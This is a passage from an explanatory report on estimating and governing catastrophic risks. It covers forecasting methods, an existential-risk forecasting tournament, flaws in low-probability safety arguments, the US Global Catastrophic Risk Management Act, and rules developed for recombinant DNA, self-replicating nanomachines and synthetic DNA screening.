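| Fault trees | Works backwards from a disaster through the failures that could cause it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
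| Bayesian networks | Adds dependencies between failures to a similar diagram | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Applies a detailed model, for example of the climate, to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Asks one informed person | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Takes the middle or average answer of a group | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
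| Weighted opinion | Gives more weight to people who have judged well before | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Has experts compare reasons and revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Uses the price at which people trade bets on an outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on every criterion, and the three with the best overall ratings (Bayesian networks, adapted models and structured elicitation) are hard for a small group to carry out.

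The doomsday argument, the best-known analytical argument, treats a person alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Such a draw is unlikely to fall among the first 5%, so the people born so far probably make up more than 5% of the total, which limits how many are still to come. According to Beard and colleagues, different versions of the argument have produced estimates as far apart as a 20% chance of extinction within a century and a chance below 2.5% within 5,100 years.

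Toy models use more evidence but can be just as unstable. Some virologists alter influenza viruses in the laboratory to learn how they might become more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who criticized this research, and Ron Fouchier, who does it, used the same simple model to estimate the chance that it causes a pandemic. They multiplied the probability that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the probability that biosecurity then fails. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. A range that wide includes almost any threshold, so a government could not use the calculation to decide whether to restrict the work.

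Historical records have other weaknesses. If the probability that an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth is 0.004 per year, there is about a 67% chance that a century of records will contain no impact. An analyst who looked only at impacts would probably underestimate the danger, but could improve the estimate by also counting asteroids that passed close by. The record is also misleading about events that would have killed everyone, because nobody could be alive to observe a history that contained one.

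In the review, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Surveys can reduce individual errors, but their results are hard to combine. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that someone builds a superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the median answers gives a 25% chance of extinction, but the experts' own overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

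Fault trees are the most useful of the less demanding methods for choosing a measure, although they don't produce the most reliable probabilities. An analyst starts with the disaster and asks which failures could cause it, then which earlier failures could cause those. An "and" gate joins failures that must all occur, and an "or" gate joins alternatives. If an accidental nuclear launch requires both a false alarm and a failure to check it, an "and" gate joins them, and halving the chance of either failure halves the risk. If either of two faults could set off the alarm, an "or" gate joins them, and the alarm could still go off after one is repaired.

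A planner can use the tree to find where to apply a measure without trusting its final number. Bayesian networks can also represent a crisis that makes several failures more likely at once. Beard and colleagues warn that a model that leaves out an important part of the system could give decision-makers false confidence.

They were most critical of how researchers use the methods. Many authors gave no range of uncertainty even when it would have taken little effort, and researchers kept using weak estimates after better ones had appeared. One widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that better analyses would need large investments and that analysts should design them to support decisions. He also argued that a probability means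 little without a stated severity. A "nuclear war" could involve two warheads or several thousand, and a measure that is worth its cost against one may be useless against the other.

### A tournament on the end of the world

Beard and colleagues wanted more structured exchanges between experts, especially about AI. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute organised a large one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as nuclear weapons, disease or AI. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead.

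Over four stages, the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the institute also asked participants to predict one another's answers and tested whether skill at this could be an early sign of reliability.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as evidence about each hazard.

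With a hypothetical threshold of 2%, the disagreement about extinction would matter, because one median is 6% and the other is 1%. The disagreement about catastrophe would make no difference, because both medians are well above 2%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views, despite payments for persuasion. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, particularly when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

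The format may also have contributed. One participant commented under the announcement that he had waited more than a week for most replies and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex questions.

In a later project on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This is more practical than seeking immediate agreement, because it identifies what evidence would matter.

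People who disagree this much can still agree on some measures. If the measure in the earlier example cost 0.5 instead of 10, it would be worth buying at any probability above 0.1%, and both groups would have reason to support it. At a cost of 10, only the concerned group would. Looking for measures cheap enough for both groups to support may be quicker than settling the dispute.

#### How accurate the short-term forecasts were

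When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
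|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, which gives policymakers little reason to favour the specialists' higher estimates of risk. The specialists did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

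The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of any long-term risk. The short-term results therefore give little reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates of extinction. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was no evidence that it was more accurate than the trend rule. The outcomes for the next large group of questions will be known in 2030.

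The wording of a question can affect estimates more than any of this. When the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An effect that large makes public surveys nearly worthless for estimating extinction risk. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

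A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are badly suited to producing forecasts people can act on. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field, and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-term ones.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Some assessments put a danger so low that no measure against it seems worthwhile. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that people should not take such numbers at face value. A report that puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion gives only the probability if its own argument is sound. The full probability also includes the case in which the argument is flawed:

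P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Here *X* is the disaster, *A* means that the argument is sound and ¬*A* means that it isn't. The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The last part of the formula then comes to one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The correction hardly matters for larger risks, because adding one in a million to a probability of 10% makes no practical difference.

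A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. One statistical study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.
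- **Model.** American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **Theory.** In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at between 20 and 40 million years. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.

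A safety argument for the collider experiments at Brookhaven did contain a mistake. Physicists had considered whether collisions might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One influential analysis put the danger below two in a billion per year, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and the stars have survived. That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk it reported.

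The collider had run for five years on a flawed safety report before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the flaw. Observers can exist only where planets have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and concluded that the risk was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues also calculated how low the risk of disaster from CERN's newer collider would have to be to be acceptable. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They found no good basis for a figure that low, though they were open to further arguments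 for one.

One objection is that a hidden mistake could mean the risk is lower than the report claims. Ord and colleagues reply that when the reported figure is already close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out.

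The formula's weak point is the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, which they admit is the hardest to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example falls from about one in a million to two in a billion. The formula shows why a tiny estimate is unreliable, but it can't supply a better one without a guess at this probability. It is more helpful in choosing what to do next. Refining the original calculation achieves little once most of the estimated risk comes from a possible flaw in the argument, while a second argument that doesn't depend on the first can reduce the chance that both are wrong.

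A later study of possible black holes at CERN took that approach. It argued that any black hole would evaporate, that one that didn't would probably keep its electric charge, and that a stable, neutral one would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still observe. There would be danger only if all three arguments failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend that independent teams repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to demonstrate the risk.

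The formula also applies to safeguards. Suppose engineers calculate that a containment system will fail once in a million uses, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the system will fail once in ten uses. The overall failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times what they calculated. Testing the system would be more likely to reveal such a mistake than repeating the same calculation more precisely.

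### Starting from the options

These difficulties suggest that analysts should list the possible measures first and then study only the uncertainties that affect the choice between them. The risk analyst Adam Finkel proposed this in 2011 under the name "solution-focused risk assessment". The US National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) had similarly advised agencies to consider the available options before starting an assessment. The Council's 1983 "Red Book" had kept assessment conceptually distinct from the choice among options.

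A health ministry might have enough money to stockpile masks or to install better air filters in hospitals, but not both. If both measures help only in a severe respiratory pandemic, the probability of one can't affect which measure is better, because it changes the value of both in the same proportion. The ministry would do better to find out whether staff will wear the masks and how much virus the filters remove. It needs the probability of a pandemic only to decide whether to buy anything.

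This approach avoids a lot of unnecessary research, but the result depends on the initial list of measures. The analysis won't reveal a better measure that nobody has thought of, and an industry that helps write the list could leave out measures it dislikes. The approach also helps little with dangers that nobody has recognised yet. Somebody had to suspect that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer before anyone could compare replacements for them. Researchers therefore still need to search broadly for hazards, though they often don't need a precise probability for each one.

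Seth Baum planned to combine the two kinds of work for global catastrophic risks as a whole. Baum (2015), in *What Are the Best Ways to Prevent Global Catastrophe?*, described an "integrated assessment" at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research organisation. Its researchers would take three steps and go back and forth between them as necessary:

1. Estimate how likely each risk is, when it might occur, how severe it would be and how it interacts with the others.
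2. Estimate how much each intervention would reduce the total risk, what it would cost, and what moral and legal problems it would raise.
3. Compare the interventions with what people are already doing, to find where extra effort would achieve the most.

Studies of one risk at a time would miss a measure's effects on other risks. A food reserve, for example, may look expensive if we count only its protection against volcanic eruptions, but not if we also count its protection against nuclear war and crop disease. It also matters whether somebody else is already paying for a measure, because even an excellent one may then not need more money.

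Baum used nuclear war as his example of the whole cycle. His group published a study in 2013 on the probability of one type of nuclear war, and in 2014 it worked on how people could survive a nuclear winter. It also discussed its ideas with officials and the United Nations to learn which actions were realistic. Baum thought the best action would differ from person to person, since an AI researcher and a climate diplomat have different skills and opportunities. There might therefore be no single correct ranking of actions.

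The plan requires estimates of every major risk and of each measure's effect on all of them, but estimates in the tournament differed widely even for a single risk. In 2020, Beard and colleagues still described integrated assessments as at an early stage. A government agency can ask a narrower question about its own budget and powers, which requires far fewer estimates.

### The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

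In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires both a risk assessment and a plan. Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of a larger bill. The Act assigns the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must consult officials from across the government, including the Treasury and NASA.

The U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Bostrom's definition also includes outcomes other than extinction. Global catastrophic risk covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

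#### The assessment

The Secretary had to send Congress a report within a year, by 23 December 2023, and must send another every ten years. Each report has to include:

- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately
- an analysis of the most worrying threats, with separate estimates for each where these are feasible and credible
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
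- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
- an account of what limits the government's ability to assess the risk, and proposals for assessing it better

The U.S. Code also requires the report to recommend new laws "to support the evaluation and assessment" of these risks. It does not require a comparison of measures to prevent a catastrophe, although the Secretary may add other matters. Congress could therefore receive a report that meets every requirement and still not know which measures to fund.

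RAND, an American research organisation, wrote the first assessment, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, the Department of Homeland Security published it around the end of October 2024, some ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, it summarises what causes the risk, how uncertain it is and whether it is likely to change in the next decade. It estimates likelihood and consequences only where RAND considered this feasible.

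RAND's assessment went somewhat further than the law required. According to a description on the bookseller Menrva Books' site (2024), it also identified known and potential mitigation strategies for all six hazards, because the wider purpose of the Act is to reduce risk. RAND's five overall recommendations are much more general.

| Recommendation | Missing detail |
|---|---|
| Make comprehensive risk assessments part of managing these risks | Which decisions the assessments should inform |
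| Fund a larger, coordinated federal research programme to reduce uncertainty and improve risk management | How much money, and which uncertainties affect a decision |
| Develop plans and strategies when adequate evidence supports the assessments | How much evidence is adequate, and who decides |
| Expand international dialogue and collaboration | With which countries, and to reach what agreement |
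| Adapt planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve | Which plans should change, and how |

As worded, these recommendations are goals. The first two call mainly for more assessment and research. The third could cause delay if officials took "adequate evidence" to mean a precise probability. Under the threshold rule, evidence is adequate once every plausible estimate leads to the same choice, which can happen while the estimates still vary widely. The fifth partly guards against waiting for precision because it accepts that some uncertainties will remain.

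#### The response strategy

The Act is more specific about emergency planning. The Secretary has to add an annex to each of the government's interagency operational plans, with a strategy for meeting the basic needs of American civilians after a catastrophe. The strategy must describe how the federal government would work with states, charities and allied countries, warn people in periods of heightened danger, and increase supplies of critical goods.

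Under the U.S. Code, the planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, possibly including transport, energy, communications, water and health care. They must also assume that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are fighting a war or cannot help much for some other reason.

None of these assumptions requires a probability or even a named hazard. An official can plan how to distribute water when there is no electricity or working local government, whether the cause is a solar storm or a nuclear attack. The annex could therefore go ahead without the assessment, and a better estimate of the danger from supervolcanoes would do little to improve it. But the annex would deal only with the aftermath, so it wouldn't make any catastrophe less likely.

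Within a year of the annex's addition to the plans, the Act also requires the head of FEMA to lead an exercise to test the strategy, and within another year the Secretary must report the results to Congress. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex itself, so neither of these deadlines starts to run until officials finish it. The Secretary must also recommend actions and further legal powers that would help carry out the strategy. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

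The Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026) describes a bill that would make FEMA an independent agency, outside the Department of Homeland Security. The two officials who share the work on catastrophic risk would then lead separate agencies. A committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill 57 to 3 in September 2025, but it had not reached the full House as of July 2026. The next assessment is due by December 2033.

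## How were dangers from genetic engineering and nanotechnology turned into rules?

In February 1975, a conference of biologists wrote down safety measures for genetic engineering, although none of them could state how likely the danger was. American laboratories soon had to follow rules based on their work. Later groups tried to write rules for self-copying machines, DNA made to order, and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Some of these rules are precise enough for an inspector to use, but others have never been binding.

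### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join pieces of DNA from different organisms in a test tube. Biologists call the product recombinant DNA, and they usually put it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, people feared that harmful genes could make the bacterium transmit cancer.

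In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but most researchers complied.

The pause gave them time to write more lasting rules. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as contentious and gruelling. Its conclusions appeared that June in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which set out two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of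 an experiment's design, and they should match it to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

The statement sorted experiments into four levels.

| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Physical barriers | Biological barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Ordinary good practice, such as laboratory coats and no food at the bench | None |
| Low | The organism is new, but probably no more harmful than its host | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates a mist | None at first, with safer hosts as they became available |
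| Moderate | The product might cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, safety cabinets and air pressure that keeps leaks inside | Hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The damage could be severe | Airlocks, showers, and treatment of waste and exhaust air | Hosts and carriers that have passed rigorous tests of their inability to survive |

Above these levels was a short list of experiments that nobody should do with the facilities then available.

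Biological containment was a more original idea than sealed rooms, which protect the public only while staff follow the procedures. A bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory will die if it escapes. The conference therefore asked biologists to modify the organisms they worked with as well as their laboratories.

Berg and colleagues acknowledged that those present disagreed about how dangerous the work was, but added that few people, if any, thought the method was free of risk. A four-level scale needs only a rough ranking, so people who would have given very different probabilities could still accept it. Berg and colleagues also advised researchers to start with strict protection and adjust it as knowledge improved.

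#### From a conference statement to a condition of funding

The Asilomar conference couldn't punish anyone who ignored its recommendations. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that bound the researchers it paid. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes the conference's recommendations as the model for the NIH's rules.

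The guidelines made biological containment measurable. They required that, in the middle grade of weakened host, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve a piece of foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so spilling it all could release about 10,000 cells able to preserve the DNA. If physical barriers held back all but one cell in a million, a million cells would escape, and the expected number able to preserve the DNA would be 0.01. As with the defence layers described earlier, the two failure rates can be multiplied if the barriers fail independently.

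Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent more than a year breeding a strain that met this standard, and the NIH approved it at the end of 1976. The strain grew poorly, and researchers found it awkward to use. After Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without approval, the NIH took away some of his funding for ignoring the rules.

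Companies that did not take federal money could ignore the guidelines. Cities could also add their own rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents studied it. The panel recommended letting the work proceed with some extra precautions, and the council wrote those precautions into local law in 1977.

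The NIH began loosening its guidelines at the end of 1978 because new evidence had lowered estimates of the danger, and within a few years most experiments needed only modest precautions. Specialists in gut infections had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even when it carried foreign genes. Government scientists had also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

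Researchers could learn in this way because the hazard came in small, separable pieces that they could test on animals. It is still hard to say how much harm the rules prevented. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, but that could be because strict containment worked or because the danger was slight from the start. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a study of the Asilomar conference that Katja Grace wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. It notes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a success for scientists who foresaw a danger. Grace interviewed Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore, among others, to check whether this was true. Even an accurate account of what the scientists did can't show what would have happened without them.

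#### What the conference left out

The organisers of Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory safety. Setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings made agreement easier, but it left a large gap, because laboratory safety rules would not have restrained a state that wanted dangerous organisms. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building up a secret programme to make weapons from engineered microbes.

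Critics also objected to who attended the meeting. Molecular biologists had a professional interest in resuming their work, and the only representatives of the public were the journalists who reported on it. Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because they alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The Cambridge panel is some evidence that wider participation need not lead to a ban, since its members had no stake in the research and still approved most of it.

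The narrow scope of the conference helped make its rules precise. The participants all knew how a laboratory works, so they could match barriers to hazards. If they had also had to settle the ethics of human enhancement, they might have produced only statements of principle. This justifies the narrow agenda as a first step, but not treating the rules as a full response to genetic engineering.

### Self-copying machines

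In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that people would one day build assemblers, molecule-sized machines that place atoms one by one. An assembler that could make anything could also make another assembler. Drexler warned that if such machines could run on ordinary matter and sunlight, they might outcompete plants and bacteria and consume the living world. He wrote that people who followed nanotechnology already knew this threat as the "gray goo problem".

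He supposed that a machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself and that every copy does the same. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth. The calculation leaves out energy and raw materials, which would slow real machines long before then. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated that replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere without giving off enough heat to be noticed.

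#### Guidelines without an industry

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped found, wrote rules for these machines before anyone could build one. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, Drexler discussed safeguards in 1986, and members of the institute debated regulation throughout the 1990s. The ideas were developed at a workshop into the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1999–2000.

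The guidelines' central rule was that an artificial replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making the replicator depend on an artificial fuel or nutrient, as Bostrom also suggested in 2002, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve and favoured ones that investigators could trace to their makers.

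This engineering advice is quite specific, but no one could enforce it as regulation. The industry it addressed did not exist, and the Foresight Institute could only publish the advice. It had no power over any future company or army, whereas the NIH could withdraw a grant.

#### Removing the dangerous ability

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing did not require free-living replicators. The Foresight Institute's announcement, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), presented their paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", as a scientific answer to an exaggerated fear. Runaway replicators were physically possible, but nobody could build them with the tools of the time.

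The alternative was a factory that might fit on a desk. Inside, tiny devices fixed in place would assemble small parts, and larger devices would join these into products. One product could be a second factory, so output could still grow exponentially. But the devices would get their power, purified chemicals and instructions from outside. A device that broke loose would be about as dangerous as a robot arm unbolted from a car plant, since it could not move, get its own power or chemicals, or store the plans for a copy.

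A design change of this kind can be simpler than containment, because containment has to succeed every time. Suppose 10,000 sites keep dangerous replicators, and each site has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of letting one out. The chance of at least one escape is about 10% in a year and about 86% over 20 years. Guards and inspections would have to continue for as long as the replicators existed. If the replicators lack the parts they need to survive outside, an escape is harmless and the number of sites hardly matters. An inspector can also check a design once, before anyone builds it.

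The free-living version would also be harder to make. It would need to find fuel, process impure materials, move, and carry its own instructions, and none of these abilities would help a manufacturer. The safer design would therefore also be the more profitable one, which isn't the case when tighter confinement makes a product less useful.

This argument covers only accidents. Someone could still try to build a destructive replicator on purpose, and the safe factory might help by making precise parts cheaply. The redesign also didn't prevent the production of weapons, which Phoenix considered a more serious danger than runaway machines, since a factory able to make almost anything could produce vast numbers of weapons that don't copy themselves.

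#### Rules that nobody could test

Chemists disputed whether the machines were possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in a 2003 exchange with Drexler that no mechanical device could place atoms with the control assemblers would need. As of late 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

The guidelines therefore have no record of success or failure. The absence of grey goo is not evidence that the rules work, because we would also see none if the rules were useless or the machines were impossible. Nobody knows whether companies or armies would accept the safer designs, or whether a clever engineer would find a flaw in them.

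Regulators who dealt with "nanotechnology" turned to a more ordinary danger, the possible toxicity of very small particles. Since 2013, for instance, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to label such ingredients "nano". Products containing these particles were already on sale, so officials could test them and impose rules on the companies selling them.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

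Companies have made DNA to order for decades, and their number keeps growing. The danger became concrete in 2005, when scientists announced that they had rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006, when somebody bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial seller that had not properly checked the buyer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the main point at which someone can still stop misuse, because synthesis turns a sequence on a computer into physical material.

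Careful sellers already run the two checks described earlier, comparing each order with databases of dangerous sequences and looking into the customer. Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, describes this routine in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and calls the existing arrangements useful but "largely an honor system". Checks cost money and delay orders, so a competitor that skips them may win the sale. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) regard this as a free-rider problem, in which careful firms bear the cost and careless ones share the benefit.

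That is why many sellers want to be regulated. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory checks, along with Nobel laureates, security specialists and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

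#### Voluntary and binding rules in late 2026

The United States has moved furthest. Its government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and a 2024 framework told recipients of federal money to buy only from sellers who screen. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, sellers would at first have checked sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), and later those of at least 50. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

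The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new duties. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines that make DNA may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

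Sellers previously vouched for themselves, but NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

| Place | Instrument | Who has to comply | Penalty | Status in November 2026 |
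|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science money, and the suppliers who want to sell to them | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility | In force in stages |
| United States | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | Gene synthesis providers, whoever their customers are | Would depend on the final law | Before Congress |
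| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None | Published; ministers considering a law |
| European Union | Proposed European Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Under negotiation |

The British guidance describes much the same practice. As *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains, sellers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated information every 18 months. Buyers should say when an order contains a sequence of concern and show a legitimate use for it. The UK government justified a voluntary approach partly by judging that wider access may cause only "a small increase in biosecurity risk". It has since become more worried, and in August 2026 The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists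 using AI for bioweapons* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that ministers were considering making the checks compulsory.

The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, arguing that national rules on such products either differed or did not exist. Member states would audit the sellers. Health ministers first debated the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*, and records held by the Austrian Parliament show that governments were still exchanging working papers on it in mid-September. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

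#### Known gaps

The American policy is almost fully specified, with a named actor, action, threshold and test. Its weakness is that it binds only recipients of federal funding. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a terrorist is unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy can stop a terrorist only indirectly, if suppliers find it easier to screen every customer than to separate those with grants from those without. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to join.

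*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays three specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA, as reported in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary checks to verified ones, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the policy would make misuse harder, but worried that a buyer could collect material in small amounts from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules do not cover machines already in laboratories, since the government only encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back. She also noted that biologists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

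The rules also apply only within national borders. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening arrangements that outsiders can identify. Because large companies are more likely to screen, this count of companies probably understates the share of orders screened. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases and that American requirements could plausibly reach about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers will want access to the market. China has no national screening rules, but some of its biggest suppliers have joined the industry's voluntary scheme. An attacker could still look for a supplier that does not screen.

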